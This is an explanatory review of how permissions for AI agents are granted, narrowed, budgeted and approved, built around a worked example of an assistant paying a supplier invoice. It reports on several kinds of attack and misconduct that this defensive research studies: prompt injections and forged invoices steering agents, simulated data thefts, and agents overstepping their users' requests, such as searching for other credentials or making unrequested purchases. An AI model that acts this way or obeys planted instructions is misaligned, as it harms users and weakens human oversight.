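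Token exchange has been a proposed standard at the IETF since January 2020, but the proposals for agents are drafts, which lapse after six months unless renewed. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed a way for users to authorise agents to act on their behalf, and lapsed in February 2026. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, argue that many groups are reinventing existing mechanisms and should combine standards instead of designing new protocols. Their July draft treats an agent as another program that needs a name, a short-lived key and an OAuth token.

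Even people who want to build on OAuth disagree about how much to add to it. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) defines no new token fields and uses token exchange to narrow authority. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) adds structured fields for the agent's task, its operating limits, the delegation chain and any requirement for human oversight. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover chains of agents. Extra fields would let a token describe Ana's grant more fully, but they help only if the bank's software can interpret them.

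Ibrahim and Li think a token is the wrong place to keep a delegation, because its contents are fixed once the issuer has created it, whereas agents form new chains as they work. They would store delegations as links in a live graph, which the system checks at every request. An agent may open a folder only if a chain of links leads to the agent from a user who may open that folder, and only while the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. Their design still accepts OAuth tokens as evidence of identity, so it is more a layer on top of OAuth than a replacement for it. It assumes one central system that every agent can reach, which is easier to arrange inside a company than between Ana, her bank and an agent supplier.

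Hushmesh, a company developing its own alternative, raises a more radical objection in a comment under NIST's August post. It argues that an agent inherits every weakness of the organisation that runs it, including its administrators and key storage, and that existing identity systems don't show outsiders these dependencies. Hushmesh wants a new foundation that lets outsiders verify each dependency cryptographically. The problem is real when agents from several companies work together. For Ana's grant, where one bank issues the credential and checks it, OAuth seems sufficient to record who acted for whom, though recording the chain doesn't limit what each agent in it can do.

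### Narrowing a token through the issuer

When the assistant passes the job on, it should pass on less authority than it has, which is called attenuation. The payment agent needs to pay one invoice, so it shouldn't receive a token that stays valid until Friday and can pay any invoice.

With token exchange, the assistant or the payment agent asks the issuer to create a new token with a smaller scope or a shorter life. Each step is visible to the issuer, which can refuse it, but each step also requires a message to the issuer, so delegation stops if the issuer is unavailable.

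RFC 8693 allows each new token to be weaker than the one before, but does not require it. Muruaga (2026) makes the same criticism in *Bounded Agents*, arguing that recording a delegation chain is not the same as attenuating it. In the RFC's own example of delegation, both input tokens have 50 seconds left when the issuer makes the exchange, while the new token lasts an hour and has the same scope as the subject token. The difference in lifetimes is reasonable because the input tokens were meant only for the issuer.

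Kasselman and colleagues recommend using a more restricted token inside a service. If the bank's payment system consists of several smaller programs, the first one exchanges the access token for a "transaction token" tied to one transaction and its details, such as the amount. Someone who steals the transaction token from a log can't use it for a larger payment.

### Narrowing a token without the issuer

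An agent can also narrow a credential without contacting anyone. Birgisson and colleagues at Google showed how in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon is a token made of an identifier, a list of conditions and one signature. The signature is computed with HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and some text into a short, fixed-length value. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but working backwards from the result to the key is impractical.

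The bank keeps a secret key K and picks an identifier for Ana's grant, say "grant-2291". It computes a starting signature from these two, then uses each signature as the key for the next:

| Who computes it | Text | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | grant-2291 | sig0 = HMAC(K, "grant-2291") |
| Bank | supplier = 88 | sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "supplier = 88") |
| Bank | amount ≤ £500 | sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "amount ≤ £500") |
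| Bank | date ≤ Friday | sig3 = HMAC(sig2, "date ≤ Friday") |
| Assistant | invoice = 1043 | sig4 = HMAC(sig3, "invoice = 1043") |

In general, sig(i) = HMAC(sig(i−1), condition i). The bank gives the assistant the identifier, the three conditions and sig3, but none of the earlier signatures. To pass the job on, the assistant adds the invoice number as a fourth condition, computes sig4 and gives the payment agent the identifier, all four conditions and sig4 in place of sig3.

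When the payment agent presents this macaroon, the bank looks up K, repeats the calculation and compares the result with sig4. It then checks the request against every condition. The payment must go to supplier 88 for invoice 1043, be at most £500 and arrive by Friday. The bank must refuse the request if it doesn't understand a condition, because otherwise it would be ignoring a limit that somebody set.

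Suppose the payment agent deletes the fourth condition so that it can pay a different invoice. The bank would then expect sig3, but the agent has only sig4 and would have to reverse HMAC to recover sig3. Deleting the £500 limit would also fail, because the agent would have to rebuild the chain from sig1, which it never received. Adding "amount ≤ £900" would not raise the limit, because the bank requires every condition to hold and the £500 limit is still on the list. Each holder can therefore add restrictions to the macaroon but can't remove them.

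The assistant still has its own copy with sig3 and could give that to the payment agent by mistake or because of a prompt injection. The mathematics prevents a recipient from widening the authority it received, but doesn't force the giver to narrow that authority before passing it on.

Checking a macaroon also requires K, and anybody with K can create new macaroons with no conditions. That is fine while the bank both issues and checks them. But if the bank wanted ten other companies to accept Ana's macaroon without asking the bank each time, it would have to give them all K, and any of them could then forge macaroons.

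Biscuits, a later open-source format, solve this with public-key signatures. The bank signs the first block of conditions with its private key, and any service can check that signature with the bank's public key, which can't be used to forge one. The first block also contains a new public key, and the token includes the matching private key. To add a condition, the assistant writes another block containing another new public key and signs it with the private key from the token. It then replaces that private key with the one that matches the newest public key and passes the token on. The payment agent can add blocks in the same way. It can't cut the token back to an earlier block, because it would need the private key that the assistant removed. Biscuits are larger than macaroons because they need a signature and a key for every block, while a macaroon has one short signature however many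 conditions it contains.

By default, neither format records who added a condition. The bank sees that somebody restricted the token to invoice 1043, but the one-off keys in a Biscuit don't identify anyone. Token exchange records the actors but doesn't guarantee that permissions narrow. To get both, an agent system has to combine the two approaches, for example by having the issuer name the assistant and letting the assistant add conditions itself. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes Attenuating Authorization Tokens, an agent protocol specification that already supports offline narrowing. The holder can restrict the tools an agent may call, the arguments it may use, how long the token lasts and how many times agents may pass it on.

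### Limits that several agents share

Suppose Ana also limits total spending to £1,000 for the week. The assistant has many invoices to process, so it starts ten sub-agents and gives each a credential that lets it spend at most £500 in total. Each credential is weaker than the assistant's own, as attenuation requires, but together they let the sub-agents spend £5,000.

Attenuation compares each credential with the one it came from, but doesn't add up the credentials that came from the same source. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves the general point with two agents that share a budget of 10. Each agent correctly sees that nothing has been spent and makes a valid purchase of 6, so together they spend 12. More careful checking by either agent wouldn't help, since neither can see the other's spending.

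One remedy is to divide the budget in advance. If each of the ten sub-agents gets £100, they can't exceed £1,000 and needn't communicate. But none of them could then pay the £480 invoice, even if the other nine had spent nothing. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) states the rule for agents that can create further agents. An agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives to its children must not exceed its own budget:

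own spending + sum of children's budgets ≤ own budget

An agent with no children can spend only its own budget. If every child's branch stays within that child's budget, the parent's branch must stay within the parent's budget. Repeating this step up to the assistant shows that all the agents together can spend no more than Ana's £1,000.

When an agent delegates, the system has to transfer part of its budget rather than copy it. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, a single operation removes the money from the parent and gives it to the child, so a crash halfway through can't leave both with it. The design also doesn't refund a payment request merely because it gets no answer, since the payment may still have gone through and a refund could let a second agent spend the same £480. Retries cause a similar problem because a restarted sub-agent may look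 like a new one with a fresh allowance. The paper cites a collection of 63 budget overruns in working systems.

The other remedy is a shared ledger, which lets any sub-agent use whatever remains of the £1,000. With macaroons, the bank is the natural place to keep it, because all ten sub-agents' macaroons descend from grant-2291 and still contain that identifier, so the bank could count every payment against it. The bank must check the total and record the new payment in one indivisible step. Otherwise, when £500 remains, two sub-agents could each ask to pay £480, and the bank could approve both payments before recording either. If the sub-agents also paid through a second bank, the two banks would need a common ledger, or Ana would have to split the £1,000 between them.

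Muruaga puts the shared state in a gateway, a program outside the model that every agent's request has to pass through. The gateway holds a signed record of the session, which includes the chain of agents, their permissions and limits on six things: the number of delegation steps, total potential damage, the number of irreversible effects, data sensitivity, activity across domains and computing cost. At each delegation, the gateway narrows the permissions and carries forward what the chain has used. It updates the totals before each action.

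None of the six ceilings is a sum of money, though a ceiling on irreversible effects comes close. In one of Muruaga's tests, the gateway blocked an agent that tried three transfers under a limit of two. Two payments of at most £500 each would keep Ana's total to £1,000, but the bank would have to enforce the £500 limit because the gateway doesn't check the details of individual requests. Muruaga also proves that the potential damage can't grow from one agent to the next along a chain. That proof compares an agent with its parent and doesn't cover the combined damage from ten siblings. To hold them to a joint limit, the gateway has to count all ten against the same running total.

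Shared state can also catch harmful combinations of actions. One sub-agent may read Ana's confidential files and another may send email, and neither permission is dangerous alone. Muruaga's gateway records the kinds of action already taken in a session and blocks forbidden pairs, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside. In 544 simulated data thefts from a public benchmark, this cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. When Muruaga removed one pair from the forbidden list, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded, so the protection depends on someone listing the right pairs. An agent also completed fewer of a set of banking tasks with the gateway (58.8%) than without it (68.8%), even with simulated human approval for the actions that needed it.

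The gateway keeps its record of past actions for one session. In another of Muruaga's tests, an attacker read the data in one session and sent it out in the next, and the gateway allowed both actions. Ana's grant runs until Friday and may span dozens of sessions. A weekly total would have to persist across all of them, or each new session would start again with the full £1,000.

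## Writing permissions that fit a task

Somebody has to write down the limits on Ana's grant before any system can enforce them. Suppose she tells the assistant to pay her supplier Acme £480 for its June invoice, number 1043. The bank could turn that instruction into a permission in several ways, but each has a flaw.

### One payment, three permissions

The simplest permission is a broad OAuth scope such as "payments:write", which lets the assistant make payments from Ana's account without limiting the payee to Acme or the amount to £480. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as confusing operators with operations. An OAuth scope covers an operator (TRANSFER), but the user has a specific operation in mind (transfer $100 to Bob).

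RFC 9396, a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets the assistant send a structured request in place of a label:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "payee_account": "Acme, ending 3391",
  "max_amount": { "currency": "GBP", "amount": "500.00" },
  "valid_until": "Friday 23:59"
}]
```

The standard specifies the outer format and a few common fields, such as "type" and "actions". The bank defines the rest, so another bank's software might not be able to process this request.

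The third version is a signed payment instruction that works once. Ana's banking app shows her the payee's account, the invoice number and the amount, £480. If she agrees, the app signs those details and a serial number with a key stored on her phone. The bank records the serial number when it pays and refuses to accept that number again.

| Permission | Would wrongly allow | Would wrongly block |
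|---|---|---|
| Broad scope | Any payment, to anyone, for any amount | Almost nothing Ana wants |
| Structured request | Paying the June invoice twice, or paying July's as well | The June invoice if a late fee raises it to £505 |
| Single-use instruction | Paying a fraudster, if the account number came from a forged invoice and Ana didn't notice | A corrected invoice for £470 |

The tighter permissions allow fewer wrong payments and block more right ones. All three would pay for goods that never arrived.

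### What a permission can limit

A permission usually starts with a resource and an operation, and existing scopes are often too broad on both. *OAuthHub* (2026) compares what apps from Google's marketplace request with what they use. Canvas requests full access to a user's Google Drive, but it only reads files so that the user can pick one to hand in as an assignment. A Slack add-on can see, edit, create and delete all files in the Drive, but it only needs to create files and change who can see them. The developers are only partly to blame, because Google often offers no narrower scope.

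Limits on a call's arguments, the values passed with it, can allow a payment to Acme and block one to a thief. Many agent systems don't check these arguments. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits common frameworks for building agents and finds that they control which tools an agent has but by default don't authorise each call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds a limit on the data a tool returns. If the assistant asks for one invoice and the tool returns the whole folder, the assistant has received more than the task needs, even though it called the right tool with the right arguments.

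Budgets and limits on the number of uses require the service to keep a record of earlier requests. The serial number on Ana's signed instruction also makes retries safe. If the bank's reply gets lost, the assistant can send the same instruction again, and the bank will pay at most once. If the assistant asks for a new instruction instead, the bank may pay twice.

Time limits can involve more than an expiry date. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft from August, gives the example of a home hub that may turn on the lights and the coffee maker at 7 a.m. on weekdays. OAuth has no standard way to express that condition, so each device maker has to invent one. An ordinary scope also can't express a rate, such as at most 100 downloads an hour.

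A permission can also depend on the environment, such as staging or production. Reversibility matters too, because Ana can set looser limits on payments she has an hour to cancel than on instant transfers. But the service, not the permission, determines whether an action is reversible, as Railway's two ways of deleting a volume showed.

Adding all these limits lengthens the list of permissions an owner must approve. Chen and colleagues warn of a "scope explosion" in a home with hundreds of devices, where the list would contain thousands of permissions.

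Detail can also disappear between the policy and the credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential without error and lets the agent write to Bob. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that the system has broken:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

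Here P is the policy the user approved, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E gives the effects those controls allow. The function α describes these effects in the policy's terms. The policy must permit every effect the controls allow. The implementation of Ana's £500 ceiling fails this test if the bank puts only "pay:supplier-88" in the token and doesn't store the ceiling anywhere else.

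### When the agent finds its steps as it works

To pay the June invoice, the assistant first has to find it. The invoice may be in Ana's email, in a shared folder or on Acme's website. A list of permissions written on Monday must either cover all three places, including two the assistant doesn't need, or risk leaving out the one that holds the invoice. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks on Monday for help planning a picnic. The assistant needs her calendar and the weather forecast immediately, but it doesn't need permission to book until Tuesday, after it has chosen a park.

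The permissions an agent needs can also depend on the plan it chooses. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report. In one, the agent processes approved records on the user's own system. In the other, it retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, even though the task can be done without them. A tool that trims that plan's permissions to the minimum will still approve far more access than the first plan needs.

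They therefore want agents to consider permissions while choosing a plan. If A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs and G is the set that the current grant allows, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G. It should ask for more permissions only if it finds none. Some plans can't be ranked against each other, for example when one reads sensitive files locally and another sends less sensitive ones to an outside company.

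The agent may need some access just to find out which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permission in stages. Ana's assistant could start with read access to messages from Acme and get permission to pay only after it knows the amount.

### Deriving permissions from the task

People won't write a new policy by hand for every task, so researchers have built systems that derive one from the task. The main examples are Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025, *Progent*), MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025, *MiniScope*) and Conseca (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025, *Contextual Agent Security*).

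| | Progent | MiniScope | Conseca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's request and the list of tools; later, what the tools return | The agent's plan and each service's list of scopes | The user's request, the tools' documentation and context that a developer has marked as trusted |
| Output | Rules on tools and their arguments | The cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan | Permitted calls, patterns for their arguments and a reason for each |
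| Method | A language model, with a solver to compare versions | An optimisation program | A language model |
| Enforcement point | Between the agent and its tools | Between the agent and the services, with the credentials hidden from the agent | Before each tool call runs |
| Main assumption | The user's request is honest | The scope lists are accurate and the user decides sensibly | The trusted context really is free of attacks |

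A Progent rule for Ana might allow the payment tool when the payee is Acme and the amount is at most £500. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow one, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. As the agent works, a language model proposes updates to the rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the calls the new policy would allow, A(P′), with those the old one allows, A(P). If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy allows no additional calls and takes effect automatically. Otherwise, somebody has to approve it.

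That check prevents an attacker from adding permissions without approval, but it doesn't guarantee that a narrower policy is a better one. Suppose the first policy lets the assistant pay up to £500 to any account, because Ana didn't give Acme's account number. The assistant then reads a forged invoice, and the model narrows the policy to the account printed on it. The solver accepts the change because it adds no permissions, but the assistant can now pay only the thief. If the first policy had named Acme's real account, switching to the thief's would have needed approval.

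Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, which has ten other scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the low rates come more from the model that wrote the rules than from the solver's guarantee. When the first policy was never updated, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded.

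The tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They excluded attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, so they omitted two travel scenarios in which an attacker steers the agent towards a different legitimate hotel.

MiniScope works with the scopes that services already publish. The agent submits its plan as a list of calls, and the solver looks for a set of scopes that covers every call at the lowest total cost:

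minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of API methods the scope authorises. The choice of scope isn't always obvious. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods accept more than one scope, and the scopes' names can be misleading.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether MiniScope's permissions were small, not whether it stopped attacks or let agents finish more tasks. They had a language model write requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, then compared the solver's choices with those of other language models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest set of permissions 70–83% of the time, while two open models found it 20–34% of the time. Most of the stronger models' errors granted more access than the task needed. MiniScope added 1–6% to the agent's running time.

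The solver also found excess permissions in commercial products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that gave it access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods included ones that change and delete email, although the connector offered only reading.

MiniScope doesn't control what an assistant does within a scope. If "pay suppliers" is one scope, the solver can keep the assistant from changing Ana's account settings, but it can't distinguish Acme's invoice from a forged one. Zhu and colleagues chose scope-level permissions because finer ones would mean asking the user more questions.

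Conseca is designed to use more context without letting an attacker write the policy. A developer decides which information to trust, such as the user's address book and the time of day, and the model that writes the policy receives only that information, never the body of an email. Tsai and Bagdasarian tested it on 20 file and email tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Averaged over five runs, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes.

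The security test of Conseca used a single planted email with instructions to forward messages about urgent security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked this in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in urgent emails. That exception is reasonable, but it shows the limit of the design, because a model that can't read a message has little to base a policy on when the user's request is to follow the instructions in it.

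### When there is no smallest permission

MiniScope's solver always returns an answer, but some tasks have more than one. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined Microsoft's and Google's tables of the operations each scope allows. Xu calls a grant minimal if it is sufficient for the task and no other sufficient grant allows only some of the same operations. Two minimal grants can each allow an operation the other doesn't, so neither is smaller.

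An agent that needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can use either of two scopes. One allows 286 methods across 10 services and can change BigQuery data. The other is read-only but allows 565 methods across 27 services. A developer who wanted to allow the fewest methods would choose the first, while one worried about damage would prefer the second.

Xu found no single smallest grant for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's. Xu built the tasks from the structure of the tables, so real agents may meet the problem more or less often. Microsoft's official risk levels only sometimes help in choosing between grants. One task involving app permissions could use a grant that reaches 355 endpoints or one that reaches 11, but Microsoft rates both at 4, its highest risk level.

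Language models avoid plainly excessive grants but are less reliable at choosing among the remaining options. Six frontier models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1%, another option was at least as good as the model's choice on all four of Xu's measures: operations, write access, services reached and administrative power. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This seems right because the choice depends on which risks worry that person most.

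### Mandates and evidence of consent

A permission can also serve as evidence. If Ana later disputes the payment to Acme, the bank will want to show what she agreed to. Chen and colleagues distinguish authority given in advance from evidence created at the time of the action. A scope such as "parks.book" shows that the assistant was allowed to book parks, but not that the user agreed to pay $25 for a particular one.

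Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates for both purposes. In its original form, a user who was present signed a cart mandate for an exact basket at an exact price, much like Ana's single-use instruction. For purchases made in the user's absence, an intent mandate set conditions such as which merchants the agent could use and when the permission ended. It also contained a description of the purchase in ordinary language, which the agent wrote and the user confirmed. Somebody has to judge whether a pair of shoes fits such a description, whereas software can check a merchant against a list. A separate payment mandate showed the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

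*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) proposes a more general record. The draft was submitted to the IETF in March and expired in September. In its example, a user tells an agent, "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night". The agent turns this into a rule that a computer can check and sends it to the issuer. The issuer shows the user a sentence about adding items under $50 to the cart during the 11 November promotion, valid until 23:59. When she clicks to confirm, the issuer signs a record of the displayed text, her click and the time, and puts this record in the token. The token also refers to the rule, which the service enforces.

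This is good evidence that the user saw and accepted the sentence, but weaker evidence of what she meant. The agent chose $50 as the meaning of "cheap". The draft also treats "night" as midnight to 6 a.m. in one place, while the screen shows a deadline of 23:59. The record can omit the user's original words, since the draft makes a reference to them optional.

The signed sentence also doesn't quite match the rule. The screen shows "under $50", but the sample rule allows any transaction of $50 or less. The rule doesn't restrict the agent to adding things to a cart or limit the number of transactions, so a service that enforced only this rule would let the agent buy ten items at $50 each. The signature protects both texts from tampering, but somebody still has to check that they mean the same thing.

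### Errors in translation

Sharma and colleagues want to spare Ana from approving each call. In their design, submitting a task authorises exactly the operations needed to carry it out faithfully, and services check every call against the task. The agent's permissions therefore depend on the first interpretation of her sentence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that such an interpretation can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may produce a broader permission than the user intended.

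Models misread a permission more often when the sentence leaves more out. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested models on requests to a company help desk, in a simulated organisation of 252 people, devices and other entities. Several models were almost perfect on requests that needed no context. A request such as "Pay Acme's June invoice" needs context, because the model must work out which account belongs to Acme and which document is the June invoice.

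In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) got much worse results when they had a Claude model translate 372 access rules from English into Rego, a language for policies that software can enforce. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the rules came out correct. This rose to 50.3% with a pipeline they built, which splits each sentence into its parts, compares these with a list of known roles and resources, and tests and repairs the code.

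In most of the single prompt's failures, the model returned no code, which is harmless in the sense that somebody would notice. It produced code for only 77 of the rules, and 74.0% of these passed every test, compared with 90.9% for the pipeline on the same rules. The errors in code that ran are more worrying. Five of the 77 rules limited people to records they owned, and the single prompt dropped that condition from three. It also left out a condition such as "pending" from four of the nine rules that had one, and wrote no working prohibition for five of the eight rules that needed one. A missing prohibition may do no harm if the system refuses everything by default, unless another rule allows the action. With so few cases, the percentages are rough, and the rules came from ordinary organisations, not from tasks given to agents.

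A rule that passes the pipeline's tests may still be wrong, because the pipeline writes the tests from its own reading of the sentence. If it misreads "the assigned nurse" as "any nurse", the rule and the test may contain the same mistake. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate test writing from rule writing.

A small mistake in a pattern can also widen a permission without anyone noticing. Tsai and Bagdasarian print a sample policy for answering urgent work email, with the explanation that recipients must be on the user's work list. The pattern requires only that an address contain "@work.com", not that it end there, so it would also accept eve@work.com.attacker.example. The same policy requires the word "urgent" in the subject line, which would block a reply to an email titled "Server down". The explanation mentions the subject-line rule, but a user who read only the explanation wouldn't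 learn that the address pattern is too loose.

One remedy is to translate the policy back into English and compare it with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests this by planting errors in correct policies and asking a model whether the source sentence states each rule. The model caught 98.3% of wrong resources, 95.0% of wrong actors and 86.7% of wrong actions. The planted names shared no words with the right ones, so mix-ups between similar names, such as "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Holdings", might be harder to catch. In one test, a person checking every warning, including false ones, would have had to reread 15.7% of the sentences.

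For Ana, that could mean rereading one line before the assistant pays. The comparison can reveal a wrong payee or a missing spending limit, but only if her sentence included the correct payee or limit.

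## Asking for approval and remembering the answer

If a late fee raises Acme's June invoice to £505, Ana's £500 limit blocks a payment she wants. She could have set a higher limit on Monday, but it would have applied to every invoice. If the assistant can stop and ask her instead, she can keep the grant narrow and add permissions as they are needed.

Each question interrupts her, though, and if the assistant asks about every step, she'll probably start clicking yes without reading. To ask only rarely, it needs permission in advance for everything it does without asking. South expected people to face thousands of requests as agents spread, and warned that giving permission in advance conflicts with least privilege.

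### Approval by reflex

Phones had this problem before agents did. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept them all or do without the app. Research by Felt and colleagues in 2012 found that few people paid attention to these screens or understood them (cited in Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*). Later phones ask for a permission, such as camera access, when an app first needs it, so the user can see what the request is for. But people also get used to prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to security dialogues after seeing them repeatedly.

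Coding agents can ask for approval far more often than phones do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default about every file it wrote and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives the figure as 97%.

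An approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are reading. If 97% of requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97% of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't agree to everything. (A plan also gives people more to object to, since they may simply think it is bad engineering.)

To test attention directly, Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

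The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces these prompts. Low stakes can't explain the decline during a session, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked faster.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to do this (61%) as the others (67%). Reviewing code doesn't protect them from a command that deletes data or exposes a password, because the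 finished code may not show that the command ran. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at requests.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee said that reviewing requests defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

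Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. The reports cover only cases of harm, so they can't show how often automatic approval works well.

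### Letting a model or a rule decide

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They found that users often had to choose between frequent questions and automatic review that they could not inspect or control. For example, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action under a permission policy, and users could not give it in advance.

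Anthropic has moved towards automatic review. It launched "auto mode" for Claude Code in March 2026, at first only on Team plans and with an administrator's approval, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported. In August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans.

In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A separate model reviews riskier actions, such as most shell commands, before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it. If a user says "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), the reviewer should stop the agent from deleting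 branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the local ones. It should also block an agent that searches for other credentials after an error, as PocketOS's agent did. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated a vague instruction or an earlier approval as consent. It did better in the later tester study, blocking 89% of the commands that humans had mostly approved. The change probably helps users who were approving by reflex, but it may leave careful users worse off. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

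Users can also set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Some participants decided on every action, and others only on those a model referred to them. The rest chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

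People who wrote rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, so most decisions came back to them. They answered 10.9 questions on average instead of 18, but saved little time overall because setting up the rules also took time. They stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% among people who decided on every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had explicitly approved 133, so answering fewer questions evidently didn't make them more careful. The groups may have differed somewhat, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the rules group.

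### What "always allow" stores

When a user clicks "always allow", a coding agent typically saves a rule and checks later actions against it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, read the source code of eight coding agents and found that four store permissions that later tasks can reuse. The table shows what each of the four would save if a user always allowed "chmod 644 note.txt", a harmless command that lets everyone on the computer read a note but only its owner change it.

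| Agent | What it saves | What it can then run without asking | How long the rule lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | The exact command | chmod 644 note.txt | Across sessions, in the same project |
| Codex | The first words of the command | If it saves "chmod 644", the same change to any file | Across sessions and projects |
| Gemini CLI | The command's name, "chmod" | Any change to any file's access settings | Across sessions |
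| Goose | The tool's name, "shell" | Any shell command, including one that deletes files | Across sessions |

Of the other four, OpenHands remembers an approval only within the current conversation. Cline and Continue rely on general settings for a capability or a tool, and Aider saves a refusal rather than an approval.

Zhang and colleagues ran the four storage methods through a series of ordinary programming tasks and measured what share of the later actions that would have needed approval at the start could run without it. With Goose's method, the share was 100% after one task. With Gemini CLI's, it was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. Codex's and OpenCode's methods reached only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks, so remembering the first few words was almost as restrictive as remembering the whole command.

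If Ana chose "always allow" for the £480 payment to Acme, the effect would depend on which of these ways her assistant stored the approval. An exact rule would cover another £480 payment to Acme, even if it paid the June invoice a second time. A rule for the command's name would cover any payment to anyone, and a rule for the tool would cover everything the assistant can do at the bank.

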